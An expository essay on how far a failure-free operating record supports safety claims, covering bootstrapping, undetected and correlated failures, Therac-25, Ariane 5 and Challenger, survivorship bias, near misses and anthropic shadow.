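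Prior evidence also helps when it doesn't show that the system is free of faults. For self-driving cars, 90% prior confidence that they are a hundred times safer than the target would cut the distance they must drive without a death from 275 million miles to 69 million.

Bishop and colleagues describe how this worked in the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software that shuts down the reactor was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence from its development, testing and analysis was strong enough to support that claim. A review then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut down the reactor. Regulators accepted the weaker claim based on how the software had been built and analysed, and extensive testing under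 realistic conditions later supported it with high confidence.

### Bootstrapping

The best defence of relying on clean records is that nobody has to prove a system safe for its whole life before switching it on. Operators need only enough confidence for a limited first period. If the system runs through that period without a failure, the longer record justifies a longer second period, and so on, a process engineers call bootstrapping.

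It works best when a system has a real chance of being free of faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of surviving *n* flights without a software failure as

P(no fault) + P(fault) × (1 − *p*)^*n*

where *p* is the chance that faulty software fails on a given flight. The second term shrinks as the flights add up, but the first does not. If the software has a 90% chance of being free of faults, then it has at least a 90% chance of never failing.

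Rushby and colleagues give the example of the Airbus A320 family, which had made more than 62 million flights by the time they wrote. Flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights, too few to support a prediction about the lifetime of a whole aircraft type. But when regulators certify a new type, they need confidence only in, say, the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then adds to the evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. Rushby and colleagues think this explains why certification works in commercial aviation, and they proposed to check whether realistic numbers fit the explanation and whether certifiers find it plausible.

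Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate that an assessor who starts with 90% confidence that a system has no dangerous fault can be at least 94% confident that it will get through five times as much operation as it has already completed. By this calculation, 1,000 test flights would justify another 5,000, and those 6,000 would justify another 30,000. Seven such steps would bring the total to more than 62 million flights.

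Even someone who thinks it only 50% likely that a system has no fault can be 95% confident that it will run without failure for a further period one-fifth as long as its failure-free record so far.

A growing fleet uses up its permitted operation in less calendar time. With a fixed number of vehicles, two months without failure justify ten more. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, a year without failure justifies only about another year and a half. In one of the paper's examples, a factory quadruples production after five years, and the period the record can support drops from 7.2 years to 4.5. A company can use such calculations to decide how fast to expand.

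Bootstrapping cannot provide the confidence needed for the first step. Strigini (2025) illustrated the early risk in a workshop talk. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner types have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one in a hundred flights. A passenger on a new type would then face a risk of up to about one in a thousand per flight, almost all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong. Making the safety claim for the good types stricter would hardly change this risk.

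Early operation without accidents lowers the risk that an assessor must allow for. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers an assessor who is 80% confident that a system has at most one accident in 100,000 missions. If that claim is wrong, an accident could be almost certain on every mission, so at first the assessor can guarantee only that the risk on the next mission is no more than about one in five. After 1,000 missions without an accident, the guaranteed limit falls to one in 10,000, which is still ten times the risk in the original claim.

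Bootstrapping also cannot rule out a fault too rare to have appeared yet. If the assessor assumes only the initial 90% confidence, the guaranteed confidence rises for the next period but falls back towards 90% for longer future periods. To reach 95% confidence in a future period a hundred times as long as the past one, the assessor must start with about 95%. The method justifies operating for the next period, but a company that commits to a much longer one is relying on its original judgement.

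The argument is weakest for systems too complex for anyone to believe they are free of faults. Bishop and colleagues do not expect such confidence in a self-driving car that ordinary people can use on any road. They suggest starting instead from a belief that accidents are very rare, which has nearly the same effect over a short period. With 80% confidence in no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, a month without an accident in one test car would justify three more car-months at 90% confidence. They consider this approximation acceptable for roughly the first 100 car-months. The initial 80% confidence would have to come from simulations, test tracks and experience with similar vehicles.

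## What makes past operation a poor guide to future safety?

The running times calculated so far are the best case. They assume that people notice every failure, that each use is an independent test, and that future use will resemble past use. When one of these assumptions is wrong, the same record supports a much weaker claim, or sometimes none.

### Failures that nobody notices

If people notice each failure only with probability *d*, the expected number of recorded incidents in *n* uses falls from *np* to *npd*, and the upper bound from the rule of three becomes

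*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*)

If people notice every failure, a million uses with no noticed failures show with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than 3 times in a million uses. If people notice only one failure in a hundred, the same record supports a limit of only 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the system would have failed about 300 times in the million uses, and we would expect people to have noticed about three of those failures. An assessor who cannot rule out the possibility that people notice no failures cannot use the record to set an upper limit on the failure rate.

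Ladkin therefore holds that these statistics can be used only if every failure is detected, including any hidden by another failure. For some systems, it is hard to tell whether a failure occurred at all. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that can override a self-driving car's plan. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To find out which, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and their answer depends on the simulation they use.

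### Records that leave out the kind of failure

A monitor like this can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but a log may record the failure without its type. Salako and Muhammad asked how much this missing detail matters to an assessor who uses conservative Bayesian inference, which already assumes the least favourable prior that the evidence allows.

In one example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that a monitor makes no more than about one error in nine billion decisions, and needs to be 95% confident. While the monitor makes no errors, it doesn't matter whether the log would record the kind of error. After some 900 billion correct decisions, the monitor makes one error, and the assessor's confidence drops below 95%. Restoring it to that level takes roughly ten billion more correct decisions if the log doesn't record the kind of error, and about ten trillion if it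 does.

Better information makes the requirement stricter because a good monitor's rare errors might nearly all be false alarms. If so, a missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one, and an assessor who knows only that one error occurred cannot take that into account. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never miss a danger, a single missed danger reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of further operation restores it.

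These are worst cases with illustrative targets, so they don't show how large the gap typically is. But they do show that a cautious method can give what Salako and Muhammad call "dangerously optimistic conclusions" when the data lack detail. They propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failures consistent with the log and using the lowest answer.

### Uses that are not independent tests

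A thousand uses count as a thousand tests only if the result of one use does not affect the chance that the next will fail. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons to doubt that this condition holds. A self-driving car that meets a sudden change in road conditions may make several mistakes in a row, and rough weather may put an aircraft's control system under growing stress. Between such episodes, there may be long stretches in which hardly anything could go wrong.

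In one model, *x* is the chance that a system fails on any given use, and *λ* is the chance that one failure is followed by another. If *λ* equals *x*, the uses are independent. If *λ* is 1, the system either succeeds every time or fails every time, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − *x*, however long the record is. Suppose *x* is one in a hundred. The chance of a thousand successes in a row is about 0.00004 if the uses are independent, but 0.99 if *λ* is 1. In the latter case, a thousand successes are no stronger evidence of safety than one. Ten thousand copies of a program with a leap-day fault behave much like a system with *λ* equal to 1, because they all work until leap day and then all fail together.

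Nobody knows *λ* for a real system, so Salako and Zhao let the assessor express some doubt about independence. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and needs to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. Each success raises confidence if the assessor is certain that the demands are independent, but if the assessor even slightly suspects that failures cluster, the guaranteed confidence rises for a while and then falls.

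A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose the assessor considers three possibilities:

- **A good system (75%)** fails once in 100,000 demands, independently.
- **A poor system (20%)** fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands, independently.
- **A poor system with clustered failures (5%)** fails just as often, but its failures all come together, so it has a chance of about 0.9999 of completing any number of demands without one.

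| Demands without a failure | Chance that a good system gets this far | Confidence that the system is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 30,000 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 300,000 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | under 0.001 |

The first 30,000 successes make the ordinary poor system unlikely, so confidence rises. But even the good system should fail about ten times in a million demands, so the clustered system better explains a record of a million demands with no failures. Salako and Zhao note that a poor system could have such a record because the test cases may have been unusually easy or the check for failures may have missed some. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), they warn that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic".

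The effect disappears if the system might have no faults, because a fault-free system would also complete a million demands. If the assessor assigns a probability of 70% to that possibility and 5% to clustered failures, confidence rises towards about 93% and levels off there, since a clean record of any length is equally likely under both explanations. This helps the bootstrapping argument, but it also limits the confidence that a record alone can provide.

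A record with a few failures can be more reassuring than one with none. In Salako and Zhao's example of self-driving cars, a long clean record eventually reduced confidence, while records with some failures allowed confidence to approach certainty. A failure followed immediately by a success shows that the failures do not all occur together.

### When the check for failures may be broken

Testers decide whether each result is correct by using what engineers call an oracle, which may be a second program, a table of expected answers or a person. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied what happens when the assessor is not sure that the oracle works.

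In one example, an assessor is initially 99.6% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. After the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence falls to 66.8%.

The assessor's initial beliefs explain the drop. If the specification is correct, the system probably fails about four times in 10,000 demands, which is well within the target but implies about seven failures in the tests. With a working oracle, the chance of seeing none was below 1%, whereas a broken oracle, in this model, passes every test. Seeing no failures therefore raises the probability that the oracle is broken from 0.6% to 47%.

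Confidence in the system falls here because the assessor thinks a mistake in the specification could make both the oracle and the system wrong. The probability that both the specification and the oracle are wrong rises from 0.4% to 33%, and a system built to a wrong specification would probably fail often. A broken oracle would normally make the tests worthless without making the system look worse.

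Software and its tests can share a mistake when both are based on the same faulty requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, according to Daniels and Tudor, the software that pushed the nose down did what its requirements specified, but those requirements were unsafe if a sensor failed. The software would have passed a test against them.

The 17,921 tests are an extreme example. Littlewood and Wright found it by searching numerically for beliefs that would produce the effect, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. They deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that a broken oracle passes everything. They also assume that the tests perfectly represent real use, so the example does not cover tests that are too easy. In other examples, where the software had also passed formal verification, more testing raised confidence, with only a very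 slight decline after long runs. If the claim is that the system will never fail, tests without failures cannot count against that claim, because a perfect system was certain to pass them.

### The same fault in a different machine

Even when people notice every failure and the uses are independent, a change in conditions can make unchanged software more dangerous.

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, where staff had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before the first serious accident. In March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she wanted electrons, then went back and corrected the entry. One part of the program had already chosen settings for X-rays, while another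 part positioned the hardware for electrons, and nothing checked that the two agreed. The patient should have received 180 rads, but his dose was later estimated from simulations at 16,500 to 25,000, and he died five months later.

The fault appeared only when someone edited the entry quickly. The hospital's physicist had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce it. Nobody had changed the machine, but the operator had gradually become faster with experience, which may help to explain why two years passed without an accident.

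An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, and then did not trip again for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing entries had triggered the fault. It was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for that protection.

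The Therac-20's record was good evidence that the machine, with its protective circuits, would not overdose patients through this fault, but weak evidence that the software would be safe without them. The software had been failing for years, but people noticed only blown fuses and had no reason to record a dangerous software failure. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, and that heavy past use does not make a program safe in a new system.

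Poor reporting then made the Therac-25's own record look better than it was. After the first accident in Tyler, the physicist asked AECL, the Canadian manufacturer, whether it knew of any other overexposures. By his account, AECL's staff said they knew of none, although the company knew of at least one accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier. Tests could not reproduce the problem, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same fault gave a second patient a fatal overdose. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes how AECL had also used the software's past performance to justify an assumed rate of one software failure in 10,000 hours.

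The European rocket Ariane 5 reused guidance software from Ariane 4, which had flown successfully many times. The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold only fairly small numbers. The value always fitted on Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, so the value overflowed, and the rocket was lost less than a minute into its first flight in June 1996. Daniels and Tudor cite the accident as an example of how a small change in operational profile can be catastrophic. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because the chance of this failure on an Ariane 4 flight path was essentially zero.

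### What "proven in use" requires

Standards such as IEC 61508 and its counterpart for cars, ISO 26262, allow developers to argue that a component is "proven in use", meaning that its past operation justifies relying on it. Ladkin, like Daniels and Tudor, sets out conditions that operating history must meet before the usual statistics apply to it. Most of these conditions correspond to a way the records above misled people.

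| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The software version is the same | An update introduces a fault |
| The hardware is the same | The new machine lacks a protective circuit |
| The mix of inputs is the same | A rocket flies a different path |
| Someone detects and records every failure | Staff replace a fuse and carry on |
| No unknown feature of the surroundings matters | The software depends on a signal that was always present |

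Ladkin gives an example of the last condition. A developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The program had no use for location data, and the developer had deliberately avoided relying on GPS. But when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with a good GPS signal would not have revealed the dependence.

Even one unusual input can make a record misleading. Some critical software stops doing its normal job and enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's operating history will usually not include that mode. If the combination occasionally occurs in a customer's application, the software will fail there, even though every other input matches the history.

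Ladkin also considers a customer who wants to run a safety function on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than three times what the rule of three requires for integrity level 3. Ladkin still thinks the argument is close to infeasible, because the full sequence of inputs from start-up to shutdown has probably never occurred twice, and nobody could show that future sequences will match past ones. This seems stricter than necessary if it means that the same sequences must recur. Pollsters can estimate the views of voters they did not interview, provided that they chose their sample at random. But the customer would still have to show that the application will draw its inputs from the same mix as earlier ones did, which is hard when the application is new.

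Some reactor protection systems meet these conditions much more easily. Each time such a system has to act, it starts from the same state, reads its sensors for a short period, responds, and resets. One demand therefore has little influence on the next, and engineers can describe fairly well what a demand looks like. The operating history of such systems can be strong evidence of safety.

Frequent updates make the first condition hard to meet. Daniels and Tudor say that developers must restart the count after any change, unless they can justify keeping the earlier data. Ten thousand units running day and night accumulate about 7.3 million hours in a month. If their maker releases an update every month and restarts the count each time, the record can support integrity level 2, which requires 3 million hours at 95% confidence. But it will never reach the 30 million hours required for level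 3, even if the units run for ten years without an incident.

### How much of an old record carries over

Discarding the whole record after every change seems wasteful, particularly when there is good reason to think the new conditions are easier. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) propose giving the old record partial credit. They ask the assessor how likely it is that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, then use conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much evidence the old record adds.

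One example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city during autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The car doesn't change. Difficult scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The assessor needs to support only the weaker claim that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000.

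After 200 summer scenarios without a failure and none in winter, the guaranteed confidence in the claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, and winter driving beyond that adds almost nothing. About 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would raise confidence as much as the 1,000 winter ones.

Confidence in the car's safety levels off as winter driving accumulates because the assessor sees a 10% chance that summer is worse. A car that is safe in winter but unsafe in summer would also have a clean winter record, so that record is no evidence against this possibility.

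Suppose a very long winter record rules out the possibility that the car is unsafe in winter. The assessor initially put the probability that it is safe in winter at 80%. Up to 10 of those percentage points could be for a car that is unsafe in summer, which leaves 70 for a car that is safe in both seasons. A car that fails in one summer scenario in 1,000 has an 82% chance of completing 200 without a failure, so the summer driving reduces the 10 points only to about 8. The ceiling on confidence that the car is safe in both seasons is therefore about 70 ÷ 78, or 0.9. If the assessor could justify 98% confidence that summer is no worse, the ceiling would be about 0.98.

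Once the old record is long, evidence about the new conditions, or about how they compare with the old ones, is more useful than a longer record. But the comparison depends on how well the assessor understands what makes conditions dangerous. A count of difficult scenarios captures hazards that people already know about, such as rain and darkness. At Tyler, an assessor would probably have judged that a more experienced operator made the Therac-25 safer, but her quick typing triggered the fault.

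## Why do survivors and near misses look safer than they are?

An assessor usually sees only the records of systems that are still running, because systems that failed badly have been scrapped, often along with their records. The records that remain may also include near misses counted as successes. Both effects make systems look safer than they are.

### Survivors

Suppose hospitals buy 1,000 infusion pumps of one make. Half are well built and have a 1% chance of breaking down in any year. The other half have a poor motor, which raises that chance to 20%. The two kinds look the same, and a hospital scraps a pump as soon as it breaks down.

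| Age of the pumps | Still running | Share that are well built | Average chance of breaking down in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1,000 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 10 years | 506 | 89% | 3.0% |
| 20 years | 415 | 99% | 1.3% |
| 30 years | 370 | over 99% | 1.0% |

Over ten years, 494 pumps have broken down in about 7,000 pump-years of use, which is 7% a year. The 506 remaining pumps all have clean records. A buyer who pooled those records would count 5,060 pump-years without a breakdown and conclude from the rule of three that fewer than 0.06% of pumps break down each year. This error is called survivorship bias. The buyer's figure is far too low even for the survivors, which have a 3% chance of breaking down in the next year. The rule of three works only if a breakdown would show up in the data, but here a breakdown removes the pump from the data.

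If pumps don't wear out with age, it still makes sense to choose a ten-year-old pump over a new one. The old pump has a 3% chance of breaking down in the next year, compared with 10.5% for the new one. The chance is lower because most of the poor pumps have already broken down, not because any pump has improved. The old pump's record is therefore good evidence about that particular pump, but a poor guide to how reliable a new pump of the same make will be.

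How someone chose the records affects how strong the evidence is. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is very weak evidence for the diet, because the researcher could have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence.

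Engineers can make the centenarian mistake when they certify machines. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, describes a rule for certifying rocket engines. Two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the period being approved. The obvious samples were the "fleet leaders", the engines with the most running time. Feynman argued that if a third engine and several others had failed early, the two leaders might just be unusual. He thought the limit should then be half the running time of the engines that failed early.

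### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the idea that the longer something such as a book or a technology has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. In the simplest version, anything has an even chance of doubling its age. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gave the same odds for an observer with almost no opinion about the failure rate.

The pumps follow this pattern only for a while. Their average chance of breaking down falls steeply in the first twenty years, but it can never go below 1%, because that is the chance for a well-built pump, the best kind in the class. For the Lindy effect to continue, there must always be a few systems more durable than the typical survivor.

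The systems also must not wear out. A person of 90 has survived longer than a person of 20 but has fewer years left, and a real pump's motor ages too. Conditions must also stay much the same, but they changed for the guidance software on Ariane 5.

Finally, a system's long survival is evidence that it lacks a particular problem only if that problem tends to end a system's use. People keep using a program as long as they find it useful, so its age is good evidence that it is useful. Its age is evidence of security only if insecure programs tend to drop out of use, and nobody could stop using OpenBSD because of its 27-year-old flaw while the flaw was unknown.

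Some systems do get better with age because people repair them. The shuttle's main engines had roughly 16 serious failures in about 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had studied each problem and apparently solved many of them. Feynman still thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or about one per 500 missions for each engine.

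### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. It can make a system look safer or more dangerous, depending on what people record.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a rocket's design is seriously flawed. With the flaw, one flight in five would damage a seal, and one in ten of those flights would end in disaster. With a sound design, only one flight in a hundred would damage a seal, and the damage would never cause a disaster. A rocket of this design then returns safely with a damaged seal. If the log records only the safe return, which had a 98% chance even with the flaw, the probability of the flaw falls only to 4.9%. If the log also records the damage, the evidence is 18 times as probable with the flaw as without it, and the probability of the flaw rises to about 49%.

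Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. The shuttle program had flown 24 earlier missions without losing a vehicle. According to Motherboard's *How mistakes were made*, NASA managers had known as early as 1977 that the O-rings performed poorly in the cold, and engineers had found damaged seals after earlier launches.

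Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The 24 safe returns could not show which group was right, because a run that long had a 79% chance under the engineers' estimate and was almost certain under the managers'. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss show with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about one in eight. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two vehicles, a rate close to the engineers' estimate.

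The damaged seals were much better evidence than the safe returns. On some flights, hot gas had eroded the rings or blown past them, and the design allowed for neither. NASA officials noted that the erosion on one earlier flight had reached only a third of a ring's radius, while in an experiment a ring had to be cut a full radius deep before it failed. They concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked.

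Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion. Feynman objected that it was a curve fitted to data instead of a model based on an understanding of the cause, and that some data points were twice what it predicted. Damage varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, and nobody knew why, so nobody could be confident that the next flight would not erode a ring three times as deeply.

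A safe return with damage can be reassuring if engineers understand what limits the damage. When an airliner loses an engine and lands on the other, the landing is evidence that the backup works, although the failure still counts against engine reliability. The shuttle's turbine blades often cracked, but managers argued that the cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them before a blade breaks. Feynman wrote that this might be true, and noted that three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades that did not break.

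But NASA had reached this position by loosening its rules. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, treated a cracked blade as a failure. When cracks appeared, NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the earliest time at which inspectors had found cracks. This limit gave up the twofold safety margin that the original rule required. In some later tests, blades cracked at 1,150 seconds. Managers then proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and no engine had failed by that definition.

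The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the "normalization of deviance" in the 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. On Vaughan's account, the people who approved the flights were mostly following NASA's rules. Each time a damaged seal came back, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and treated that amount of damage as normal from then on, so each decision looked reasonable given the one before.

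Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected that Vaughan put too much weight on culture and too little on power. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Feynman's figures also fit Perrow's objection, since engineers who put the risk at 1 in 100 did not see the shuttle as safe. Vaughan's account is more convincing for the years of earlier flights, when engineers themselves helped to classify the erosion as acceptable. Both explanations can be true, because managers under pressure to launch could point to a long list of precedents.

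### Experiments on near misses

Schedules, budgets and careers were all at stake at NASA, so the case cannot show whether near misses alone reassure people. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* by having students choose the daily operations of a simulated vehicle whose wheels might be damaged. All the students received the possible payoffs, data on failures and estimates of wheel damage, but only one of the two groups also read a paragraph about near misses.

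The students who read about near misses made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk that people feel from the risk that they calculate. They argue that people judge a near miss to be a success and so feel safer, even if their estimate of the probability of failure stays the same. A series of escapes is some evidence that the official estimates are too high when the escapes are numerous and the estimates are shaky, but a few lucky outcomes should hardly change a well-founded estimate.

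The effect extends beyond students. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) describes later work by the same group on flood insurance and hurricane evacuation. Both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions if they had experienced a near miss. Pilots may make a similar mistake. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports that a different team found signs of outcome bias in how pilots assess close calls. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out.

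Near misses do not always make people complacent. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened can have the opposite effect. Field evidence is mixed too. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a 1998 study that found no sign that Hurricane Bertha's missing South Carolina in 1996 made residents less willing to evacuate for Hurricane Fran later that year.

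Other researchers have extended the experiments more often than they have repeated them. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) reports four studies, some of which asked people to rate a project manager responsible for a near miss. People led to think in concrete terms rated the manager more highly than people led to think abstractly. Kirshner attributes this to concrete thinkers focusing on the details of the case and neglecting the base rate, which is how often such projects fail in general.

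That explanation relies on construal level theory, which links abstract thinking to psychological distance. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* tested the theory across many laboratories, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. It found only limited evidence that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, socially distant, or unlikely. This result casts doubt on the explanation more than on the finding that near misses reassure people.

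### How a clean record reduces inspection

People often inspect less because of a clean record, and later clean years are then weaker evidence than earlier ones. Feynman saw this beginning to happen with the shuttle's flight software. He considered the testing excellent. An independent group checked each release as a suspicious customer would, and had found unexpected errors only about six times. Managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests because such checks seemed unnecessary so late in the programme. Feynman opposed this because programmers kept changing the software for new payloads, and even a small change in one part could cause errors in another.

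Suppose a faulty machine fails about once a year, and inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing each failure. One group of managers keeps inspection at that level. Another cuts inspection after every year in which no failure is noticed, halving the chance of noticing a failure each time. Both groups start out believing there is a 50% chance that the machine is faulty.

| Clean years | Probability of the fault, with constant inspection | Probability of the fault, with inspection halved each year |
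|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |

With halving, the expected number of noticed failures is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which never exceeds 1. A faulty machine therefore has at least a 37% chance of never having a noticed failure, and the probability of the fault never drops below 0.27. The managers would be badly wrong to treat the twentieth year as being as much evidence of safety as the first.

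Cutting inspection can still be reasonable, because inspection costs money and there is less to gain from looking for the fault as it becomes less probable. Slower cuts also do less harm. If the chance of noticing a failure falls to a half, a third, then a quarter of its first-year level in successive years, and so on, evidence keeps accumulating without limit, but slowly. After twenty clean years, the probability of the fault is still about 0.14.

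Staff can also stop reporting near misses even when inspections have not been formally cut. Design World describes research by Peter Madsen, who found that NASA recorded near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Reporting was low when the shuttle Columbia began its last flight in 2003. A piece of foam struck its wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, all of which had landed safely.

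### Disasters that would leave no observers

Someone can investigate the gap that a scrapped pump leaves in the hospital's records, but some disasters would leave nobody to investigate. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues in four steps that this makes Earth's history misleading about the risk of human extinction.

1. Scientists estimate the risk of rare natural catastrophes, such as the impact of a large asteroid, partly from how often they have happened before.
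2. Some of those catastrophes would have wiped out humanity or its ancestors.
3. Anyone who studies the record must therefore live on a planet where no such catastrophe happened.
4. The record is thus a biased sample, and the true risk is higher than the record suggests.

They illustrate the size of the bias with a supervolcano. Let *P* be the chance of an eruption in a given period, and *Q* the chance that humans survive one. Among the histories in which humans survive, the share that include an eruption is

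*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this share is 1 in 11, so the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the rate survivors would typically find in their past. As *Q* approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable estimate of the chance of events that nobody could survive.

The paper does not apply this to every hazard. It matters when an event could have destroyed our ancestors, its frequency is uncertain, and the estimates come mainly from Earth's own record. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole by studying other parts of the galaxy, so that estimate is largely unaffected. For asteroids, the paper cites a chart of known craters, in which large recent ones are missing. A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* objected that the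 apparent pattern depends on only two very large, old craters.

Thomas accepts that survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would produce, but argues that they should not correct for this, because their survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which life had a 10% chance of surviving. They compare two possible eruption rates.

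| | Eruption in half of all periods | Eruption in 1 period in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives all 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Chance of both | 0.0005 | 0.039 |

Given survival, a single eruption is about four times as probable at the higher rate, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival is about 280 times as probable at the lower rate, so the combined evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The chance of surviving one eruption is 10% at either rate, so it cancels out, and the best estimate is the observed frequency, 1 in 11.

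The shadow returns if people must take their own survival for granted, since that removes the first row of the table. A commenter on *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay that reaches much the same conclusion as Thomas, defends taking survival for granted because nobody can observe a history in which observers died out. The essay tests this idea with Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were no evidence of which gun the player had picked, there would be no reason to keep it for a second round. But keeping the same gun gives a player about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about one in 1,000 for switching.

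Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes. The Martian can clearly count life's survival on Earth as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. An Earthling with the same geological data knows nothing more about the eruption rate than the Martian, so the two should give the same estimate. Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute part of this argument, because they disagree about how learning who and where one is should affect beliefs about chance.

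*Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that the effect can still be defended by assuming that there are very many inhabited planets and that people should reason as if randomly drawn from the observers at the same point in their planet's history. It argues that the second assumption is arbitrary, because it is unclear what "the same point" would mean on another world. If people instead reason as if drawn from a broader group of observers, they get the ordinary estimate combined with a separate, disputed argument that humanity will end soon.

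The replies are stronger than the original argument because they use all the evidence, including the fact of survival. In at least one case, though, counting survival makes little practical difference. Physicists have asked whether empty space could collapse into a new state that would destroy everything nearby. Without using Earth's survival as evidence, Max Tegmark and Bostrom inferred from the planet's late formation, with 95% confidence, that such events happen on average no more than once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas counts survival as evidence and gets a limit of about once in 4.5 billion years.

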